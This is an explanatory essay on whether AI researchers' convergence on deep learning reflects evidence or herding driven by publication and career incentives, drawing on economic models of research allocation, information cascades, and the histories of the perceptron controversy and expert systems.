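# Publication incentives and paradigm herding in AI and AI safety research

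## What is herding in research, and how does it differ from justified agreement?

Herding in research occurs when many researchers converge on one approach mainly because rewards or imitation draw them to it, rather than because each has judged it to be the best. Convergence is justified when researchers adopt an approach because the evidence shows that it works better. Economists and philosophers of science have studied the difference for decades. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because most AI researchers now work on one family of methods, deep learning, in which layers of simple connected units learn patterns from large amounts of data. Supporters point to its results, but some critics suspect that papers, grants and jobs would have drawn people to it anyway. People make similar complaints about AI safety research, the smaller field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems.

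### Paradigms

The usual word for what a field converges on is "paradigm". Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used it for past achievements, such as Newton's *Principia*, that were impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from competing ways of doing the science, and open-ended enough to leave those followers plenty of problems to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he also used the word more broadly, for everything such a group has in common, including its theories, instruments and values. The broad sense is the useful one for AI. In this sense, a paradigm is a shared set of methods, problems and standards of success that most of a field works within. A field's dominant approach is the paradigm that accounts for most of its people, money and papers at a given time.

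Kuhn saw value in a shared paradigm. Scientists who lack one spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals and make little progress together. Much of the agreement comes from training, because students learn from the same model solutions and so seldom argue over the basics later. The drawback, in Kuhn's account, is that normal research "often suppresses fundamental novelties", though not for very long, because the field's best researchers keep failing to solve some problems, which eventually forces a rethink.

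Agreement among AI researchers doesn't by itself show that something is wrong, but it isn't strong evidence that they are right either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a paradigm includes the standard by which its followers judge solutions. Work within a paradigm will therefore tend to look successful to the people doing it. AI researchers can partly correct for this with benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and datasets for scoring and ranking competing methods, but they also choose the benchmarks.

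### Two routes to the same crowd

In economics, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) described herd behaviour as people "doing what others are doing rather than using their information". One of its examples is the academic who picks a topic because it is currently "hot". *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a simple model in which people choose in turn between two options, each with a private hint about which is better. If everyone can see all the earlier hints, people settle on the better option. If they can see only the earlier choices, they also end up choosing alike, but often settle on the worse option, because after a few matching choices it becomes rational to ignore one's own hint and copy (an information cascade). An observer who saw only the choices could not tell which had happened. Similarly, a count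 of deep learning papers can't show whether researchers chose the topic because of shared evidence or because they copied each other.

Definitions of herding vary. Bikhchandani and colleagues speak of a herd whenever people end up acting alike, even if they are right. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) defines herding by its result, a research programme with far more people than the optimum. The definition at the head of this section is based on causes, so it does not settle whether a programme is too large, since sincere believers can overcrowd one and careerists can happen to join in the right numbers. The 2013 paper starts from the view that competition for credit normally brings scientists close to the best division of labour. Proof that rewards drive AI researchers would therefore remove one reason for trusting how the field has divided its effort, but it would not prove that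 the division is bad.

Some choices fall between herding and justified agreement. Banerjee separates copying from situations in which an option really is more worthwhile because others have chosen something related, and such situations are common in AI. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes how deep learning benefited from graphics chips that engineers had developed for video games, then attracted investment in data and computing power that made it more attractive still. A researcher who now picks deep learning because it has the best tools is judging soundly. But those tools are partly the product of earlier choices, and nobody knows how a rival method would have done with the same investment, so the researcher's choice is rather weak evidence about the merits of deep learning.

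### Evidence that could separate them

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders may take agreement as a sign of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. That is likely when the parties share standards of evidence, when varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and when the group is socially diverse. Miller contrasts this with agreement that people would probably have reached whether or not the view was true. His example, from the historian John Beatty, is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject. The corresponding question for AI is whether researchers would have crowded into deep learning even if it had been no better than its rivals. This can't be tested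 directly, but some observations bear on it.

One sign of herding is that many researchers work on approaches they doubt. If a large share of the people publishing on an approach privately think another is more promising, something other than their own judgement is keeping them there. Surveys can include questions about this, but the answers need careful interpretation because, as Miller points out, scientists can accept an idea as a working assumption without believing it. Some eighteenth-century scientists, for example, reasoned about heat as a fluid called caloric without believing the fluid was real. The relevant doubt is about whether the approach is the best use of one's effort. A researcher may think that deep learning will never produce human-like reasoning and still think it is the best tool available.

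Sincere belief does not rule out herding either. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) argues that when institutions reward publication, the habits that produce publications spread even if nobody deliberately responds to the reward, because newcomers learn from those who succeeded. A field could fill up with honest enthusiasts in the same way, after doubters failed to find jobs. So although many doubters would be good evidence of herding, a shortage of them would be only weak evidence against it.

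Another kind of evidence for herding is that rewards depend on the approach rather than the quality of the work. The ideal test would compare the review scores, grants and posts earned by equally good work inside and outside the dominant approach, but there is no neutral measure of "equally good". Random assignment helps somewhat. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. This could reflect a bias against the unfamiliar, or very novel proposals could be worse on average. On hiring, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, use a theoretical model to show that a false paradigm may survive indefinitely if tenured scientists somewhat favour candidates who share their beliefs, though the model doesn't show that this actually happens.

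The remaining test is whether researchers change direction when the evidence changes. Those who follow evidence should leave an approach once the evidence is against it, while those who follow rewards should stay until the rewards change. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) traced the 20-year careers of more than 5,000 machine learning researchers around 2012, when deep learning began its rise. Researchers who were already successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly. Those who stayed close to their earlier work tended to publish more papers but, after 2012, had less citation impact. Career incentives may explain this persistence, but so may the time and effort needed to retrain, which an entirely honest specialist would also face. Kuhn also thought that scientists in a healthy field set awkward results aside for a time, so slow adaptation is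 evidence of herding only when it continues after the alternative has had a fair trial.

### How AI research runs

Most sciences publish mainly in journals, but in computer science a paper in a conference's proceedings is a formal publication. AI researchers compete above all for places at three yearly conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The first two date from the 1980s. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR in 2013 for deep learning. According to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), the first NeurIPS meeting, in Denver in 1987, had around 600 participants and 90 papers. The 2026 meeting has about 35,000 attendees and 7,896 papers in its main track, compared with 6,352 papers at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. Journals, which review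 submissions all year round, are much smaller in scale. NeurIPS (2026) gave places at the same meeting to 88 papers from three of them.

Peer review at these conferences works to a deadline. A handful of reviewers who do not see the authors' names score each paper, and more senior committee members decide. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track and 5,290 acceptances, slightly under one in four. Many rejected authors revise their papers and submit them to the next conference. The reviewers are mostly authors too. Bao and colleagues note that ICLR asks potential reviewers to have had at least one paper accepted at one of the three conferences, so the people who judge new work have already written papers that earlier reviewers liked.

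Few researchers wait for a paper to pass peer review before posting it as a preprint on arXiv, a free online archive, where others can read and cite it within days. This ought to make researchers less likely to copy each other blindly, because they can inspect a paper's evidence as well as its topic. But there are too many papers for anyone to inspect more than a fraction, so it is tempting to follow what others are working on.

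Topics at the conferences can change very fast. Sokolov and Kogan found that the share of abstracts mentioning coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks) more than doubled between ICLR in April 2026 and NeurIPS in December, as did the share mentioning memory for agents. The share mentioning "test-time scaling" (giving a model more computation when it answers) fell by about 40%. Papers on agents of every kind still made up only 3.4% of the NeurIPS programme. AI researchers can follow all of these fashions without leaving the dominant approach, so their quick changes of topic are weak evidence of whether they would change paradigm.

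Most researchers enter the field through a doctorate of about four to six years, often funded by a supervisor's grants, and then look for a university post or a job in a company laboratory. Hiring committees read publication lists and letters of recommendation. Reputation also helps researchers get grants, collaborations and prizes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) observes of science in general. Funding comes from public agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, from private foundations and from companies. AI companies also recruit large numbers of academics and graduates, share some researchers with universities and, as Klinger and colleagues add, sponsor popular free software for deep learning.

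These institutions sometimes reward different choices. Bao and colleagues argue that conferences take up a new paradigm sooner than grant agencies, whose panels tend to give novel proposals lower scores. A researcher who switched to deep learning early might have found it easier to publish at conferences but harder to win grants.

### Deep learning, language models and AI safety

In the 1950s, AI researchers tried to program logical reasoning directly, and in the 1980s they wrote down the knowledge of human experts as rules. Statistical methods that learn from data later became prominent. Neural networks, the basis of deep learning, spent long periods out of favour. Then in 2012 a network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, helped by graphics chips that made such networks practical to train. Deep learning soon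 led in speech recognition and translation as well. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that suits training on enormous collections of text. It led to large language models, which learn by predicting the next fragment of a text. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that scaling, the use of more computing power, data and parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), could produce one model that handled many different tasks. From late 2022, ChatGPT attracted the wider public and heavy investment. It is hard to say whether strong results or strong rewards moved researchers, largely because the two arrived together.

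AI safety research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (alignment), to understand what happens inside trained models (interpretability) and to test models for dangerous abilities. A small branch, agent foundations, uses mathematics and philosophy to study what goals and rational choice are. Researchers publish at the big conferences, on company websites and on internet forums. Relatively few organisations fund the field. AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety teams. Philanthropists support many of the independent groups, and the largest such funder has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Governments contribute through research grants and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

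### A student's choice

A hypothetical second-year doctoral student can write her thesis either on memory for language-model agents or on programs that learn by searching for short symbolic rules. She suspects that the symbolic project is more likely to matter in ten years, though she is far from certain.

On the agents project she can reuse free code and existing benchmarks, so she can expect several papers before she graduates, and reviewers will know what a good result looks like. Her supervisor and the manager of a company internship can write recommendation letters that compare her with other students in a busy area. Company laboratories are hiring for these skills. On the symbolic project she would have to build her own tools first and might have only one paper by the end of her third year. Her letters would come from two or three specialists whose names a hiring committee may not recognise.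 She would be applying for a few university posts, with a small chance that the approach would become popular again and she would be one of its few experts.

If she picks agents, her thesis adds one to the count for the dominant approach. So does the thesis of a classmate who picked agents because he thinks they are the better science. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to ask each student which project they would choose if both projects offered the same papers, letters and jobs.

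## Why would researchers crowd into an approach they doubt?

The student choosing between two thesis projects had good career reasons to pick the popular one, but in the best-known model of this question, ambition pushes researchers apart. Researchers who want a prize spread out across approaches, while those who want only the truth all crowd into one. Their crowding into an approach they doubt therefore needs another explanation. Economists and philosophers have proposed several, including some in which the researchers don't doubt the approach at all.

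### How competition spreads people out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can work it out from X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a lone chemist the better chance. Each chemist therefore has reason to use X-rays, but if they all do and the method fails on this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

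Kitcher gives each method a function p(n), the chance that it produces the answer if n people work on it. In one version, p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited labour, and k is how quickly that chance responds to extra people. The first few chemists on a method add the most, so beyond some point an extra chemist is more useful on the other one. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed. With N chemists, the best number to put on the better method is then (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k), where p₁ is its ceiling and p₂ is the other method's. Some chemists should use the worse method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A larger workforce, a quicker response to extra people and closer ceilings each make this more likely.

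Suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance is p(n)/n, which falls as more people join the method. Eventually a selfish chemist does better on the less promising method, because fewer people there would share the chance of winning. If the methods respond quickly, people settle roughly in proportion to the two ceilings, and when the ceilings are close, this division is nearly the best possible. Self-interest therefore leads some chemists to work on the less popular method even though they doubt it.

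Other traits, such as stubbornness, can have the same effect. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks their stubbornness helped geology, even if it was unreasonable at the time.

In real science, the reward usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this rule as benefiting society by the way it distributes researchers among programmes. A second discovery of the same thing adds little benefit, so it earns little credit, and a researcher considering a less promising programme has to allow for the chance that the leading one will succeed first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings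 replicate, while the rule discourages researchers from trying to replicate them. Few researchers would therefore have a reason to check whether a popular method's early successes were flukes.

These models suit races for a single discovery, such as the structure of DNA. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, point out that in most research, scientists on the same topic pursue slightly different goals and build on each other's results. This is mostly true of AI. Papers on a topic such as memory for agents don't have to share one prize, and because the big conferences accept thousands of papers a year, newcomers to a crowded topic can go on being rewarded for some time. Kitcher's result depends on a penalty for joining a crowd, and that penalty is probably weak in AI.

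### A hundred researchers and two approaches

An invented example shows how much a skewed reward might matter. Suppose 100 researchers choose between approaches A and B. A succeeds with probability 0.8n/(n + 20) if n people work on it, and B succeeds with probability 0.4m/(m + 20) if m people do. The probability of success therefore has an upper limit of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and each approach reaches half its limit with 20 people. The approaches succeed or fail independently, and the researchers on a successful approach share the credit equally.

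Each researcher on A can expect 0.8/(n + 20) of a prize, and each researcher on B can expect 0.4/(m + 20). The two are equal when n + 20 is twice m + 20, so people settle at about 73 on A and 27 on B. If the approaches succeed with probabilities P(A) and P(B), the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)). This chance is highest, at about 71%, with 74 researchers on A and 26 on B. Researchers who each maximize their own expected prize therefore divide almost exactly as a planner maximizing the chance of success would divide them. If they had all joined A because it is the better approach, the chance would have been 67%.

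Suppose the priority rule applies, so that when both approaches succeed, only the first earns credit, and each is equally likely to be first. About 82 researchers then work on A and 18 on B, and the chance of success is still 71%.

Suppose that reviewers and employers value a success on B at half its worth. A researcher on B can then expect only 0.2/(m + 20), and 92 people go to A. Nineteen of them have moved from B without learning anything new about either approach, so this is herding under any definition based on causes. B's chance of success drops from 23% to 11%, but the chance of at least one success falls only from about 71% to 70%, because B was already less likely to succeed and the extra people improve A's chance. Eight researchers stay on B because crowding lowers what each person on A can expect. *Herding and the quest for credit* describes a similar effect, which weakens a bias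 towards one programme but cannot undo it.

The result depends on researchers being right about A. If A's true ceiling is also 0.4 but they all still believe it is 0.8, they split up in the same way and do much worse.

| Researchers on A and B | Chance of success if A's ceiling is 0.8 | Chance if A's ceiling is really 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 92 and 8 | 70% | 41% |
| 73 and 27 | 71% | 47% |
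| 50 and 50 | 69% | 49% |

The skewed reward causes a loss of less than two percentage points if A deserves its reputation, and six or seven if it doesn't. Herding is therefore harmful mainly when the field overrates A. But with 92 of its 100 researchers working on A, the field has few people who could discover how good B could be.

An even split would do about two points worse than the 92–8 split if the field is right about A, and eight points better if the field is wrong. Reviewers and employers could bring about an even split by giving double credit for a success on B, though this would be unfair to the people working on A. Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, show more generally that giving some questions more credit than they deserve can raise a community's total output.

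The numbers are illustrative, and real researchers know much less about their chances. Success in AI also comes in degrees, and A and B may not be independent. If both needed the same missing idea, trying a second approach would add less to the chance that at least one works.

### When nobody wants to leave first

The example favors unpopular approaches, because the first person to work on B adds the most to its chance of success. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly at first and speed up once enough people have joined. With n people working on such a method, the chance of success is p(3n² − 2n³/kN)/(kN)² until n reaches kN, after which it stays at its maximum, p.

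This example keeps the ceilings of 0.8 and 0.4 and assumes that 20 people are enough to bring either approach to its ceiling. If all 100 researchers are on A, each can expect 0.8% of a prize. A researcher who left alone for B could expect only about 0.3%, but five who left together could expect about 1.25% each. So everyone might be glad to leave in a group even though nobody would leave alone. In Kitcher's model, this trap becomes more likely as the community grows.

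His remedy is a small amount of autocracy. A laboratory director who switches methods can bring the graduate students along, which gives the new method enough people to be worth joining. The student's symbolic project faces the same difficulty because she would have to build tools that her classmates on the agents project can download free. A large group could share that work, but the people able to move large groups may be the least inclined to do so, since Bao and colleagues found that established teams adapted more slowly to the rise of deep learning.

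This model probably best fits a researcher who doubts the dominant approach but works on it anyway. It can also be tested. If the obstacle is a lack of critical mass, funding one large group should attract others, while spreading the same money among isolated individuals should achieve little.

### Work that pays off too late

Another explanation is that rewards come sooner for work on the popular approach. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2011) asks why companies neglect technologies that are likely to matter later. An improvement to a technology that nobody uses yet earns nothing until a market appears, and by then someone else will probably have improved on it again. The first inventor earns little, even though later inventors build on the work. Acemoglu finds that a planner who counted those later benefits would choose a more diverse set of projects, and the economy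 would grow faster.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, reduces the argument to a few equations. In the model, innovation is z times easier in the alternative technology than in the mainstream one, because researchers have left more of it untouched. The alternative has a chance h of taking over each year, people discount the future at rate r, and there are q innovations a year. Companies then devote a share ((z − 1)h − r)/zq of their research to the alternative.

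If innovation in the alternative is twice as easy, h is 10%, r is 5% and q is 0.25, the share is one tenth. With the same numbers, a planner would put all the research into the alternative so that it would be ready when needed. Kortum acknowledges that this is hardly a diverse portfolio, but the example shows how far private rewards can fall short.

Kortum doubts the claim in Acemoglu's model that a crowd of researchers working on an alternative deters others because each innovation will soon be out of date. He suspects that a crowd would usually attract people. He gives the example of the electric car, which he thinks lacked good batteries because too few talented people were working on them and learning from one another. If he is right, unpopular approaches suffer from a lack of critical mass, as in Kitcher's trap, and an increase in funding might do nothing until it passed some threshold.

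Klinger and colleagues apply Acemoglu's model to AI, along with later models in which firms overcrowd the areas that look most profitable or race for the discoveries that pay soonest. These models fit AI companies better than universities, because an academic loses no sales when someone else improves on their idea, and may gain a citation.

Mandler's (2011) model in *Maximizing the value of science* fits academics more closely. In it, scientists choose projects one after another, and each can see how valuable all the earlier projects turned out to be. A follow-up to a success is worth more on average than the first project in a new field, so each scientist follows up the best existing success. They start new fields only when the old ones are exhausted.

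This can be wasteful. Suppose a follow-up in the established field is reliably worth 1, while a new field is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3 per project. The first person to try the new field expects 0, and so gives up 1. If the field works, everyone afterwards gets 3 instead of 1, and if it fails, they return to the old field. Each later scientist therefore gains 1 on average, so opening the field is a net gain for science if more than one person can follow, even though the first person expects to lose by it.

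In Mandler's model, all of the scientists may agree that someone should try the new field, yet each still has a reason to leave it to somebody else. This happens even though nobody copies anyone or misjudges the evidence. Mandler finds that citations, which pioneers collect from everyone who follows, solve the problem only sometimes, because a new field must succeed before anyone cites it. Citations can also lead scientists to open too many fields.

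Mandler takes the idea partly from particle physics. In the late 1960s, much of the field had given up quantum field theory for a fashionable alternative called the bootstrap model. Soviet physicists, who were out of touch with the fashion, kept studying gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model. AI has few groups this isolated, because preprints and public benchmarks give researchers everywhere much the same information. Mandler's assumptions fit AI rather well in that respect, but they also rule out duplicated work, which must be common when thousands of people follow the same trends.

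### Copying and early agreement

Information cascades can form without a prize or a biased employer. Banerjee described them in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. Suppose researchers choose in turn between approaches A and B. Each has a private hint about which is better, and the hint is right two times in three. She sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them, and follows her own hint if the evidence is tied.

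The first researcher follows her hint. The second also follows her own, because even if it disagrees with the first choice, the evidence is tied. If both choose A, the third researcher knows of two hints for A, which outweigh her own even if it favours B. She picks A, and so does everyone after her, but these later choices add no evidence to the first two hints.

If the first two choose differently, their hints cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. Both members of a pair are right 4/9 of the time, both are wrong 1/9 of the time, and they disagree the other 4/9 of the time. Only a pair that agrees can start a cascade, so one cascade in five is wrong. After ten researchers have chosen, the chance that a cascade has begun is 98%. If 100 researchers had pooled their hints instead, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

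Cascades are also fragile. In this example, one contrary public result as reliable as a single hint is enough to make the next researcher use her own hint again. AI researchers often see public results, so a wrong cascade about a mature approach should not last long. The model is more plausible for an approach so new that researchers have little to judge it by except who has joined it. It also explains crowds of doubters poorly, because a researcher who joins a cascade against her own hint has reasonably concluded that the crowd is probably right.

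Sharing the evidence itself can also backfire. In models that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, one of them slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far and sees the results of the colleagues she is connected to. In simulations from 2010, the methods succeeded 50% and 49.9% of the time. Communities in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better method more often than communities in which everyone saw all the results. In a fully connected community, a run of unlucky results could lead everyone to drop the better method at once, and then nobody was left to collect the results that would have shown it was better.

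Stubborn scientists also kept Zollman's communities from agreeing too soon, but communities whose scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected stayed divided for too long. Wu and O'Connor likewise warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that mechanisms that keep a field diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

The benefit of poor communication is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) shows that it disappears under many settings of the model and appears mainly when learning is hard, for example when there are few scientists and the methods are almost equally good. In image recognition in 2012, AlexNet's lead was too large to put down to luck, so learning was easier. Zollman's worry is more relevant to harder questions, such as which approach will lead to better reasoning in ten years, where a few early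 results might permanently put researchers off an approach.

Weisberg and Muldoon simulate imitation among scientists. They represent a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is a possible approach, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would learn by using it. The grid is flat except for two hills. "Followers" move towards neighbouring approaches that someone has already tried and found better, while "mavericks" prefer approaches that nobody has tried. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, and 200 followers did so in 12%.

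Adding ten mavericks to a community of 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile approaches explored from 17% to 28%, partly because the followers then had better trails to follow. Weisberg and Muldoon suggest that the ideal community has a few mavericks among many followers, because mavericks are more expensive than followers, who can borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbours.

The followers may have done badly for reasons unrelated to following. Under the published rule, a lone follower on flat ground should move to an untried approach, much as a maverick would. Yet Weisberg and Muldoon report that such followers ended up circling on their own trails. In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued that the model supported dividing labour only because of errors in it, and that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. That same year,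 Johanna Thoma attributed the mavericks' overwhelming advantage to implausible modelling choices. In her revised model, a mixture of followers and explorers helped as long as the scientists were not too inflexible and knew enough about each other's work.

The simulation's main weakness as a model of AI research is its assumption that research takes no resources and good approaches never run out. Followers in AI save a great deal by reusing code and trained models, which makes following more attractive than it is in the simulation. They also use up the easy results, which should eventually drive them to other approaches. The simulation cannot show which effect is larger, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how many mavericks AI needs.

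### Selection without intention

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, argues that rewards can spread research habits without anyone intending it. The argument rests partly on a simulation in which laboratories test hypotheses and publish the results. Laboratories that put less effort into each study get more false positives, but they also finish more studies, so they publish more. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and a new one inherits the methods of a productive laboratory, with small random changes. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings increase. Having laboratories repeat each other's studies slows the decline but does not stop it.

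A research approach could spread quickly in the same way. Suppose half of a field's laboratories work on approach A and half on approach B, A yields three papers for every two from B, and universities hand out new posts in proportion to papers. If students keep their supervisors' approach, the ratio of A laboratories to B laboratories grows by half in each generation, and after five generations 88% of the laboratories work on A. This would happen even if A yielded more papers only because it had ready-made benchmarks.

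The assumption that students keep their supervisors' approach is questionable in AI, where many researchers changed methods mid-career. Five academic generations would take around thirty years, and deep learning took over much faster. Selection can't explain the takeover by itself, so many researchers must have switched. Selection probably better explains why an approach stays dominant once it has won.

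## What happened when AI fields abandoned or clung to an approach?

Deep learning is only the latest approach to dominate AI. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks in the 1960s. In the 1980s, companies and governments spent heavily on programs built from hand-written rules, then cut much of the funding. A minority kept working on neural networks, and the rest of the field adopted them in 2012. Technical failures, slow computers and a lack of data explain much of this history, though there is some truth in the lesson people often draw from it, that outsiders are right and prejudice keeps them out.

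### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be aware of their own existence. The first machine had only 400 inputs, 512 intermediate units and eight outputs, as the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. It learned by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections leading to its outputs. An output came on when the weighted sum of the signals reaching it passed a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights would do a task, this learning procedure would eventually find one.

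For some tasks, no such setting exists. One is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output should come on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose each input is either 0 or 1 and feeds straight into an output with threshold t. Each input must be able to turn the output on alone, so each weight must be greater than t, and the two together must be greater than 2t. The output must stay off when neither input is on, so t can't be negative, which means 2t is at least t. The two weights together therefore exceed t, and the output wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and then sends a negative signal strong enough to keep the output off.

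In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved more general results. They thought a parallel machine was interesting only if it combined simple, local observations, so they studied what a perceptron could do if each intermediate unit took input from only a small part of the picture. A perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit takes input from the whole picture. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs units that take input from more points as the picture grows, and on a grid of 100 by 100 some must take input from many hundreds. An ordinary computer could do both tasks with short programs.

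All these proofs concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. On deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing this judgement an important research problem.

Neural network researchers knew about the main limitations before Minsky and Papert's book. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks, and pointed out that extra layers would remove it if someone could find a way to train them. The following year Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems. One of the two he was most pessimistic about was separating a figure from its background, which is closely related to Minsky and Papert's question of whether a figure is in one piece. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970. He argued that people can't see at a glance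 whether a large number of dots is odd or even either, and that nobody working on perceptrons had regarded the single-layer version as more than a first step.

### Why researchers left neural networks

Some researchers gave up on neural networks before Minsky and Papert published their book on perceptrons. This doesn't fit well with the common account, repeated by Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*, that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons when Minsky and Papert showed that they could not compute XOR. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved away from neural networks in about 1965, after failing to find a general rule for training more than one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". A group at the Stanford Research Institute met the same obstacle while its funding was running out. It turned to symbolic AI, in which programs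 manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and hired a former student of Minsky's to teach it the programming language.

Money was also part of the quarrel. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), could give millions and preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. But one of Rosenblatt's colleagues at Cornell said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield amendment, which required research in the Pentagon's 1970 budget to have direct military relevance. Neither man blamed the book for Rosenblatt's funding problems.

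Minsky and Papert wanted to influence where research funding went. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility" and to believing that work on neural networks was wasting funds and effort. But he denies that this was the main motive for *Perceptrons*, points out that more than half of the book consists of findings in favour of perceptrons, and complains that AI researchers took it as proof that all neural networks were bad. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that the book had ended a literature of several thousand papers. He thought it had been too thorough and had left no easy problems for students.

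Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that *Perceptrons* gained its reputation because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their field and needed to justify their claim on resources. This explains why people treated a result about single-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks. It less convincingly explains why Widrow left. Olazaran's thesis starts from the principle that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific controversy ends, because the controversy itself determines what counts as superior. Yet Widrow, who did not join the symbolic camp, gave a technical reason for leaving. Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues instead that neural networks died out in the 1960s because nobody could scale them up. Liu's view fits the departures better, but Olazaran's is more useful for understanding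 the long neglect that followed.

The historian Thomas Haigh (2024), in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, found evidence of that neglect in the major AI textbooks of the period, which dealt only with symbolic methods. One from 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build learning programs from random networks had succeeded. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so students elsewhere learned what people at a few laboratories thought was important. Research on neural networks continued during the 1970s, particularly in Europe and Japan, but much of it was about the brain and memory rather than building intelligent machines.

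How much AI lost by neglecting neural networks depends on whether anyone could have run a useful one at the time. In the discussion of Liu's essay, one participant estimated that special hardware from the 1960s could have trained a network like TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program of the 1990s, within days. If so, AI may have lost two decades of modest but useful neural networks. A computer engineer objected that such hardware would have been far too expensive and that small conventional programs made better use of scarce memory, in which case AI lost much less.

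### The expert systems boom

Historians also disagree about how symbolic AI fared after its victory. An Open University course describes severe cuts to US funding in the early 1970s as the "First Artificial Intelligence Winter". Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), arguing that the field grew steadily throughout the decade. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Haigh's lecture slides. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse, though particular laboratories may still have faced cuts.

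The boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of a specialist such as a doctor. An expert system has rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this" and a separate program that applies them. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the specialist. The best-known commercial example was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year.

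The rewards for joining in were large. Japan announced a ten-year, $850 million computing project in 1981, and the American expert systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum warned that the US would fall behind without a national effort. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Senator cites estimates that commercial investment reached around $1 billion in 1985. A few months of AI experience could be enough to get a well-paid job.

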